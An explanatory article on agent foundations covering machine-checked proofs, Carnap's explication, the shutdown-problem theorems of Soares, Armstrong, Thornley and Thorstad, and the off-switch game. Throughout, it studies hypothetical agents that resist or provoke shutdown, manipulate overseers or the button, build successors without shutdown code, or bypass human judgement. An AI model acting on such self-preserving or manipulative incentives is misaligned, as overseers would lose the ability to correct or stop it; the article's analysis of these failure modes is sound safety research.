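# Definitional adequacy in formal agent foundations

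## What a machine-checked theorem establishes and what it leaves open

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are, including what it means for a system to have goals, to reason about a world that contains it, or to accept correction. Researchers in the field want their results to hold for AI systems that don't exist yet, so they work mostly with definitions and theorems.

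One typical subject is corrigibility, the informal property of an AI that accepts and does not undermine correction or shutdown by its overseers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases a list of conditions for it from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button. It has no incentive to prevent someone from pressing the button or to press it itself. Any successor it builds also respects shutdown, and otherwise the agent pursues its ordinary task as well as it can. These conditions are easy to follow in English, but before anyone can prove a theorem about corrigible agents, someone has to decide what "incentive" and "successor" mean mathematically.

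Many of the field's definitions sit inside a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the history. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a starting state is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

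V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. Suppose a robot has two states, on and off, and can either stay on or switch itself off permanently. The reward is 1 in the on state and 0 in the off state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying on forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and switching off at once is worth 1, so the optimal policy is to stay on. If the two rewards are swapped, the optimal policy is to switch off immediately. The modeller chooses the reward function, so this calculation doesn't show whether it corresponds to anything inside a real machine.

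### What the kernel certifies

Proofs about such models can be long, and people make mistakes in long proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of each proof. The first example in Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor's *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* is the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. The Lean version introduces two real numbers a and b, followed by the hypotheses 0 ≤ a and 0 ≤ b, a colon, and the inequality. The proof comes after the inequality, and a reader who trusts the kernel can skip it and still learn what the theorem states.

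According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's official manual, when Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard and harmless, but if an author has added others, the theorem holds only if those are sound too. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool that compares the theorem's statement with a trusted copy and runs the proof through several independently written kernels. Even then, one of the remaining assumptions is that the trusted copy contains no human error, because Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its author intended.

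A statement with a correct proof can still be flawed in two ways. The Lean statement may differ from the written mathematics it translates, which is a failure of statement fidelity. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes a definition of variance that compiled without a condition the textbook needs, so the project reviews each Lean statement against its source after the proof has passed. The written mathematics may also fail to capture the informal concept, which is a failure of definitional adequacy. Someone who can read both Lean and the written mathematics can in principle settle a question of fidelity, because it compares one piece of mathematics with another. Most disputes about definitions in agent foundations are about adequacy, which requires comparing mathematics with an informal concept.

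### "Aligned preferences" in Lean

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 illustrates both failures. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. Write p ≽ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q, and p ≻ q if it finds p strictly better. The theorem is that if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p, Σ p(x)u(x), is at least that of q.

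Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) proves the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves it in Lean from four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. Continuity, which matters below, concerns mixtures of a better and a worse lottery.

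Li then uses the axioms to define an AI with aligned preferences. The definition includes a relation H for human preferences, on which it places no conditions, and a utility function that represents the AI's own preferences. Two further clauses carry the alignment:

- **Deference:** for all p and q, if H(p, r) implies H(q, r) for every r, then p ≽ q.
- **Safety:** for every p that gives a catastrophic outcome a positive probability, there is a q with q ≽ p.

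A comment in the code describes the second clause as "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes", but the clause holds for every agent, including one that ranks catastrophe above everything else. This is because ≽ means "at least as good as" and every lottery is at least as good as itself, so q can always be p.

An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries meets every clause of the definition. Its preferences are complete and transitive. It has no strict preferences, so the conditions on strict preference hold vacuously, and the condition on indifference holds automatically. Deference holds because its conclusion, p ≽ q, is always true. A utility function that assigns 0 to every outcome represents the agent's preferences. Yet few people would call this agent aligned, since it is indifferent between human extinction and any other outcome.

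Only an agent with no strict preferences satisfies the axioms, because of how the paper states continuity. In Li's version, if p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r, with positive weight on both, is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse. If q is p itself, the axiom implies that some mixture of p and r is strictly better than p. But independence implies that every such mixture is strictly worse than p, which the paper proves as a separate claim. This contradiction rules out any strict preference p ≻ r. The usual form of the axiom avoids the problem by requiring p ≻ q ≻ r, so q cannot be p. The paper's worked example of continuity uses strict preferences, so it does not reveal the fault.

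The proof is correct and the Lean code matches the written axiom, but that axiom doesn't capture the notion of continuity that economists use. As a result, the utility theorem covers only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. Trying to prove the converse, that preferences represented by a utility function satisfy the axioms, would have exposed the fault. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove both directions for their axioms, but with the weaker premise, the converse fails whenever two outcomes have different utilities. Li's printed check of the converse covers only the independence axiom.

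If the continuity axiom is repaired, the deference clause causes a different problem. According to the paper's appendix, the AI should prefer p to q if humans prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r. The code swaps p and q in the premise. If humans maximise the expected value of some utility function u, the coded premise means that humans find q at least as good as p, and the conclusion is that the AI finds p at least as good as q. An AI with the utility function −u, whose preferences are the exact reverse of humans' preferences, therefore satisfies the clause. This is a failure of statement fidelity, which can be fixed by swapping the two letters back.

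The safety clause needs more than that. In the appendix, the AI prefers "some other lottery", so the code should have q ≻ p. This change gives the clause some content, since it now implies that no lottery that risks catastrophe can be the AI's favourite among all possible lotteries. But the favourite may not be available. Suppose an AI assigns utility 1 to an outcome it cannot bring about, 0.9 to a catastrophe and 0 to the world carrying on as it is. Every lottery that risks the catastrophe is strictly worse than the unreachable outcome, so the repaired clause holds, yet the AI picks the catastrophe when given a choice between the other two outcomes. The Lean statement matches the English sentence it translates, but that sentence is a poor account of avoiding catastrophe. A corrected deference clause would exclude this AI if the human preferences in H were transitive and put the present world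 above the catastrophe. But H may be any relation, including one that leaves those two outcomes uncompared.

The same paper also describes a proof that reward models learned from suitable preference data have complete and transitive preferences, but the code, which Li marks in places as simplified, assumes this as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false axioms undermine the foundations of proofs, and this one is false as printed. By default, the code ties a model's preference relation to its utility function, but a user may substitute any other relation. A relation that contains only one comparison from the data fits that data but is not complete. A user can prove any statement in Lean from a false axiom of this kind, and the kernel will accept the proof, although the command that lists axioms would reveal the dependence.

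### Explication

Philosophers studied how informal concepts relate to exact definitions long before AI researchers did. Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing an unclear concept with a more exact one. Explication begins with examples that show which uses of the word are meant. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined truth as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend".

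Carnap offered four criteria for a good replacement for an existing concept. All four are matters of degree, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. Similarity means that the new concept preserves the intended uses of the old one. Exactness means that it has a place in a clear framework, often a mathematical one. Fruitfulness means that it helps people state laws or connect a subject with established theories. Simplicity comes last, and is used to choose between candidates that do equally well on the other three. The criteria can conflict, and Carnap was willing to give up a good deal of similarity. For example, people used to call whales fish, but biologists found a concept of fish that excludes whales more useful, and on his view they were right to adopt it.

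Carnap's own work on confirmation shows how much a definition can achieve. He distinguished two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. The first is that the probability of H given E is above some threshold. The second is that E raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If the threshold is 90%, a test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 15% confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap's distinction removes the paradox, because some of the assumptions concern the first sense and some the second. Anyone who insisted on a single faithful definition of "confirms" would have missed this distinction.

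On this view, no explication is correct or incorrect, only better or worse for a purpose. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept does not solve the problem people had with it, but only serves "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that nothing is lost if they disappear when stated precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the literature is still divided between sharpening this disagreement and reconciling the two sides.

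Carnap's answer works well for confirmation but seems much weaker for alignment or shutdown. Someone who asks whether a machine will cause a catastrophe is not confused about words, and a theorem about some other property does not help them. So in this field, judging a definition by its use already brings back most of Strawson's worry. People want theorems about aligned agents so that they can conclude something about alignment in the ordinary sense, and a definition that an indifferent agent satisfies cannot support that conclusion. The two views differ in less extreme cases, where a definition departs from the everyday concept but still yields theorems worth having. Such a departure does little harm as long as everyone who relies on the theorem is aware of it, as biologists are with whales.

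No proof in a formal system can confirm that one of its definitions fits an informal concept, because the concept is not one of the system's terms. A counterexample can refute the fit, by giving a case that meets the formal condition but lacks the informal property, or the reverse. The kernel can check the formal half of a counterexample, for instance that the indifferent agent satisfies every clause, but people have to judge that the agent is not aligned. A proof can connect one formal definition with another, as Li does for two versions of the independence axiom, but the question then becomes whether the second definition fits. The philosopher Howard Stein made a related point about Carnap, that the choice between two explications belongs in some language other than theirs. Evidence can still accumulate for or against a fit. Mathematicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a formal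 definition of computability captures the informal idea of a mechanical procedure, on such evidence and without a proof.

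## The shutdown problem theorems

The conditions for corrigibility in the previous section come from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper focuses on shutdown, a crude form of correction that is simple enough to model. It models an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, and looks for a U that meets the conditions, which it lists as five desiderata. The agent should shut down when the shutdown button is pressed (1), and should have no incentive to prevent a press (2) or to cause one (3). Any successors it creates should also obey shutdown commands (4). Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N, the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals (5).

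Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button would be enough. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to mislead them that the formal definition of deception doesn't cover.

In their model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action. Another utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses U_N when the button stays unpressed and U_S when someone presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that this can give the agent an incentive to control the button. The agent will accept a loss to keep the button unpressed if the reward for shutting down is too low, or to get it pressed if the reward is too high. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press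 it.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong's idea was to make it indifferent. Soares and colleagues examine a version of this idea that adds a correction term f, which depends on the first action a:

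U = U_N if the button stays unpressed

U = U_S + f(a) if someone presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | unpressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any of this expected utility to change the probability of a press.

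Desiderata 2 and 3 still fail. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, E[U_N | unpressed] is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | unpressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The theorem does not exclude this behavior, because it covers only manipulation that loses utility, and by the agent's calculation building the arm gains utility. They had warned that their formal description of a manipulative action was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

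The fourth desideratum fails as well. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy construction machinery. Leaving out the code that halts the machines when someone presses the button saves effort, which raises U_N by 1 but lowers U_S by 1,000. The correction term then rises by 1,001, so the agent gains 1 even if someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open, and that desiderata 4 and 5 are in tension because nobody had said how much of U_N an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient.

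### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks for an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses the button, (2) doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. Thornley's theorems start from assumptions about preferences and also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility. The model resembles an MDP but has no reward function, because it describes an agent that has finished training. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories according to the agent's own beliefs. The symbols ≽ and ≻ mean the same as in the previous section. The agent is indifferent between X and Y (X ~ Y) if each is at least as good as the other, and has a preferential gap between them if neither is.

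The first theorem concerns a state with three available actions. After Prevent, the button gets pressed with probability f, after Leave with a higher probability g, and after Cause with a still higher probability h. The actions affect nothing else. Write P for the lottery the agent expects if someone presses the button and Q for the one it expects if nobody does. There are six assumptions:

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
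|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options don't change how the agent ranks two lotteries. | If X ≽ Y given one set of options, then X ≽ Y given every set. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it will get or choose one step later and values its present actions accordingly. | Prevent = fP + (1 − f)Q; Leave = gP + (1 − g)Q; Cause = hP + (1 − h)Q |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button. | t ~ t′ if trajectories t and t′ differ only in the actions taken in states of this kind. |
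| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two lotteries that the agent ranks equally makes no difference. | If X ~ Y and p + q = p′ + q′, then pX + qY + rZ ~ p′X + q′Y + rZ. |
| Transitivity | Rankings chain together. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X. | For p > q: X ≻ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y. |

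The theorem is that an agent that prefers Q to P reliably chooses Prevent, and one that prefers P to Q reliably chooses Cause. The proof uses the third and fourth assumptions to show that P is equally good whichever action led to it, and that the same is true of Q. The three actions therefore differ only in how they divide probability between P and Q. If the agent prefers Q, Better Chances ranks Prevent highest because Prevent makes Q most likely.

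Suppose that a press is worth 4 to the agent and no press is worth 10, and that the probability of a press is 0.1 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 0.9 after Cause:

Prevent: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4

Leave: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

Cause: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

The agent chooses Prevent. Swapping the values 4 and 10 also swaps the totals for Prevent and Cause, so the agent then chooses Cause.

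The conclusion follows largely from Better Chances, so it is hardly surprising. Thornley presents the theorems mainly as a guide to solutions, since anyone who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone has to find an assumption that the agent violates. An agent can avoid the first theorem's conclusion by having no preference between P and Q. The second theorem suggests that this will be rare. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, the last of which rules out preferential gaps. If an agent that satisfies all three lacks a preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X.

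Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can end up on a short or a long trajectory, with 0 to 5 facts on either, and for a given length it prefers more facts. The agent can lack a preference between a given short trajectory and at most one long one, so it has a preference about when shutdown comes in at least 30 of the 36 short–long pairs. Utility indifference avoids this result by violating Option Set Independence, but Thornley points to the faults that Soares and colleagues found in that approach.

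In the first theorem, the agent can influence the button without giving anything up, but a real agent would have to spend time and energy to do so. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes make such sacrifices. Besides the assumptions of the second theorem, it requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories that have the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. Let ⟨i, j⟩ stand for utility i at an earlier timestep and j at a later one, omitting whatever the trajectories have in common. An agent is patient if it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, for some positive e and some k and l. So it gives up e now to gain ke later, and refuses to gain e now if it would lose le later.

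By Completeness, the agent can compare ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If it finds ⟨i, j⟩ at least as good, then by Transitivity it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it would give up e to keep running. If it finds ⟨i, shutdown⟩ at least as good, it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it would give up e to have the button pressed. More patient agents have smaller values of k and l, so they will give up more now for the same later gain or loss.

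In Thornley's illustration, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, and cares about shutdown only because it stops the discoveries. It would therefore forgo 50 facts at the first timestep to avoid shutdown at the second. If it counts a fact one timestep later as half a fact now, it would forgo at most 50, and if it counts a later fact as nine-tenths, it would forgo at most 90. An impatient agent would be safer but less useful, since long projects require patience. The theorem concerns only which trajectories the agent prefers. Whether the agent ever gives up anything to influence the button also depends on whether it gets the opportunity.

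### A request from a human

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes what these results show about existential risk. He examines the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He finds no error in Thornley's proof and challenges only one of its six assumptions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. His main complaint is that nobody in the model asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked.

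Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a human may send a request before the agent acts. The request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose it leads the agent to give a 10% chance to an outcome worth −100 if it continues. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, while shutdown is still worth 4. With the same probabilities of a press as before, the three actions come out as follows:

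Prevent: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5

Leave: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5

Cause: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.5

The agent now chooses Cause. A request would also make the agent think a press is more likely, but the ranking stays the same as long as Prevent lowers the probability of a press and Cause raises it. The same mechanism operates in the off-switch game, where a machine that is uncertain about human preferences can gain by leaving the decision to a human.

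This result is an instance of Thornley's theorem, which predicts Cause for any agent that prefers the pressed lottery, and whose assumptions allow a request to have arrived already. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether Cause is a failure. Cause violates Thornley's second requirement, but Thorstad drops that half of the requirement because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and defend building agents that want to shut down, arguing that such an agent would switch itself off if it escaped human control and so would not harm anyone. The main challenge they discuss, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down.

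The result of the rerun depends on the probability the agent gives the bad outcome and the value it places on that outcome, and the request alone determines neither. If the probability is q, continuing is worth 10 − 110q, which falls below 4 only when q is above about 5.5%. At 5% the agent still chooses Prevent. The −100 is the agent's own valuation. An agent that cares only about making paperclips may learn from the request that people expect a catastrophe, and still have no reason to stop if the catastrophe leaves its factories running. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume agents of this kind, but he thinks they would have to state and defend the assumption, and that it is neither stated nor defended in Thornley's theorem.

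Thorstad also argues that agents who care about human preferences will violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Such an agent might not care whether it had touched a button that nobody had mentioned, but it would mind having disabled the button after someone asked it to stop, even if everything that followed were the same. He concludes that the assumption is no longer innocuous once histories include requests.

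Thornley had discussed violations of this assumption in the 2024 paper. Developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, but they would have trouble confirming that the aversion was general enough. An agent could block the button, hide its misbehaviour, mislead people, threaten them or build a decoy. Training against each of these might produce several specific aversions that don't cover other methods. The aversion might also be too weak. If it lowers the value of manipulation by c in the first set of numbers, Prevent is worth 9.4 − c and Leave is worth 7, so the agent leaves the button alone when c is above 2.4. If a new opportunity makes continuing worth 100, Prevent is worth 90.4 − c and Leave is worth 52, so c has to exceed 38.4.

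Thorstad replies that developers need to train this particular aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and to resist requests to stop. He grants that it is difficult to make agents that always do what people want, but says this doesn't come close to showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, who is disobedient but "will not eat me". Thornley's theorem can't settle whether agents would have these dispositions, because it takes their preferences as given. Thorstad is right that the step to existential risk needs a separate argument about what trained agents will care about. But his examples assume agents that already care enough about people, which developers can't yet check. Experiments on shutdown resistance in language models are relevant, though their results vary with the model and with how clearly the instructions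 are worded.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The second and third theorems both need Completeness, and Thornley proposes training agents that violate it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories in which shutdown comes at the same timestep, but none between trajectories in which it comes at different timesteps.

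No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences. If X is a short trajectory and Y⁺ ≻ Y are two long ones, X would need the same utility as both Y and Y⁺. Thornley compares the agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does when the mint has chocolate chips, although they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. The first theorem makes no prediction about a POST-agent, because its pressed and unpressed lotteries have different lengths and the agent prefers neither.

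Thornley extends "same-length" to lotteries and uses this definition to answer the concern that an agent choosing at random between lengths might resist shutdown half the time. Two lotteries count as same-length if they give positive probability to the same set of lengths, even if one gives early shutdown a 1% chance and the other 99%. He argues that a competent agent never gives a possible length a probability of exactly zero, since no evidence could then change that probability. All its real choices are therefore between same-length lotteries.

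He then assumes that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability among them. For example, a customer who would be equally happy with any flavour on a prize wheel won't pay the shopkeeper to bias it. Any lottery can be divided into parts by length, and a POST-agent lacks a preference between parts of different lengths. So if one option is at least as good as another for every length, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses it, regardless of how either option affects the probabilities of the lengths. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

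His example is an agent that wants paperclips and can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.9 probability of being shut down after making 1 paperclip and a 0.1 probability of surviving to make 3. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the start, but the probability of surviving rises to 0.9, so it makes 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. It allows shutdown because that gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 on the short trajectory and 3 rather than 2 on the long one.

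The argument works only if resisting shutdown uses some resources. In the first theorem's example, Prevent used none, so Neutrality gives no reason to choose Leave over it. Thornley expects resistance to use some time, energy or computing power in almost every real case. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. He counts this as accidental resistance and suggests installing several independent means of shutdown.

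The coin-toss problem from 2015 survives in a milder form. Thornley describes an agent that earns money for its user and could build a robot that resists shutdown only if a coin toss goes well. The robot raises expected earnings from 2.5 to about 3.3 if shutdown comes late and leaves them at 2 if it comes early, so a neutral agent builds it. If the robot costs 1, expected earnings with it drop to about 2.3 and 1, and an agent that ignores the probabilities of early and late shutdown but otherwise maximises expected utility does not build it. Thornley concludes that the problem is unlikely to be serious where commitments of this kind are expensive. This is a weaker guarantee than desiderata 2 and 3, which allow no incentive at all.

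### Training in gridworlds and the meaning of "useful"

An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so ordinary training need not produce agents that lack preferences in Thornley's sense. He and his co-authors designed a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) to change this. It lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Because the agent cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose before, it can vary them only by choosing at random.

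Thorstad describes a 2026 test of DReST by Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley. They trained deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves one square at a time, collects coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. They scored each policy on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / E*[C | L = l]

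L is the length of the game, C is the number of coins collected, and E* is the highest expected number of coins that any policy can achieve in a game of that length. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time and 0 for one that always chooses the same length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that the second measure leaves out much of what people mean by usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An agent that always presses the button and collects all 100 has a Usefulness of 1. So does an agent that never presses it and collects 1, because each does as well as possible for the length of its game. A fully neutral agent, which averages 50.5 coins, also scores 1. Thorstad calls the lost coins a safety tax and notes that it grows without limit as the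 long game offers more coins. By his account, Cullen and colleagues agree that expected coins are closer to the ordinary idea of usefulness, so the disagreement is about which measure captures competence.

Counting coins is also a flawed measure, because in this gridworld the extra coins come only from delaying shutdown, so rewarding them counts resistance as a skill. Thorstad answers that longer trajectories often deserve to be preferred because the agent can do more good in them. Both points are reasonable, because an agent can stay in operation in different ways. Thornley observes that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Neutrality makes an agent unwilling to give anything up to avoid shutdown in either way.

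His own example shows how much this can reduce expected earnings. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Theft makes early shutdown 99% likely and work makes it 1% likely, so expected earnings are $100 from work and $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals because theft earns $1 more than work for each length. Thornley concedes that this is a disadvantage, but replies that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, which they might not be able to do with an agent that resists.

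Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, jailed or not, he will be better off for not having paid. The tax dodger's mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had anticipated the comparison and discussed a driver who refuses to pay $10 to protect a car from vandals. The driver reasons badly because they would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so its reasoning contains no mistake. This answers a charge of irrationality, but a user who wanted the $100 would still be worse off.

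### "Preference" and "shutdown"

Several of these disagreements depend on the meaning of "preference", and none concerns a step in a proof. Thornley uses the word in two ways. In 2024 he treated preference as a primitive relation, and a strict preference against an action meant that the agent would reliably avoid it. In 2025 he defined preference as a pattern of choice, saying that this was a technical use and not a claim about the word's ordinary meaning. On the later definition, an agent that picks the longer of two trajectories 99 times in 100 lacks a preference between them, though few people would say that of a person who behaved the same way. The agent's lopsided choices would show in its Neutrality score, which would be about 0.08 out of 1. Some economists instead hold that an agent without a preference keeps whatever it already has, and training an agent to randomise would not produce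 that behaviour.

The meaning of "shutdown" is just as open. Soares and colleagues asked what an agent should do if the signal arrives while it is constructing a building. If it drops the controls of its machines at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it dismantles everything first, parts of the agent may have to run for days. Thornley (2025) suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Being hit by a car then does not count as shutdown, so a robot can still take care when crossing a road. Under this definition, Neutrality concerns when the signal arrives, not whether the machine then stops.

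In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) define shutdown as entering one of a set of "safe states" that the agent can never leave. They prove that if all nearly optimal policies reach these states quickly in one MDP, then policies even closer to optimal take at most slightly longer in a sufficiently similar one. The theorem excludes policies that "play dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles a safe one but has a way out. The authors acknowledge that their definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, or to influence the decision improperly, as long as it shuts down later.

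Other definitions include the human instruction that Thorstad finds missing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the model and counts an agent as compliant if, once told to shut down, it never tries to block the shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) distinguish the agent's decision to obey from the actual shutdown of the agent and its subagents, and judge success by whether the expected utility for humans is at least zero. Gunter and colleagues summarise a stricter condition from the same work, under which an agent must also ensure that a shutdown command arrives whenever continuing would have negative expected utility. If humans value the outcomes as the agent does in the rerun of the first theorem, where continuing is worth −1, Cause comes closer to meeting this condition than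 Prevent or Leave, but Thornley's second requirement forbids Cause.

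## The off-switch game and agents proved to be corrigible

The theorems in the previous section concern agents whose preferences are settled before anyone reaches for the button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start instead from a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action that would give the human utility U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

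- It can act without asking, which gives the human U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.

The robot's payoff is the human's utility, which is U if the robot acts and 0 if it is switched off. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, its expected value is at least max(E[U], 0), so the robot never loses by deferring. It strictly gains if it thinks U could be positive but could also be negative. Deferring is better than acting because the human stops harmful actions, and better than switching off because the human allows useful ones.

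Suppose U is 10 or −4 with equal probability. Acting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, and deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability p:

Defer: 0.5 × (1 − p) × 10 + 0.5 × p × (−4) = 5 − 7p

The robot bypasses the human once p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. At p = 1/2 the human's answer carries no information, and deferring is worth only 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by deferring to someone whose choice is unrelated to U. In their model, this is the difference between a person pressing the switch and a lightning strike. They also give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows its task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

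### Deference that depends on beliefs

The 2/7 threshold applies only to a robot that gives the two values equal probability. If it gives probability r to the value 10, it bypasses the human when p is above 4(1 − r)/(4 + 6r). This threshold is about 4% when r is 0.9 and 0.4% when r is 0.99, so the more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain defers too readily to be of much use.

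*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the AI different information. In optimal play, the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, and adding a limited communication channel can make it defer less.

Soares and colleagues' first desideratum requires a corrigible agent to shut down when someone presses the button, whatever it thinks of that person's judgement. The robot in the off-switch game behaves this way only while it believes that the human's answer is informative enough. This is an advantage when the human is a toddler, but a serious weakness if the robot's own beliefs are wrong.

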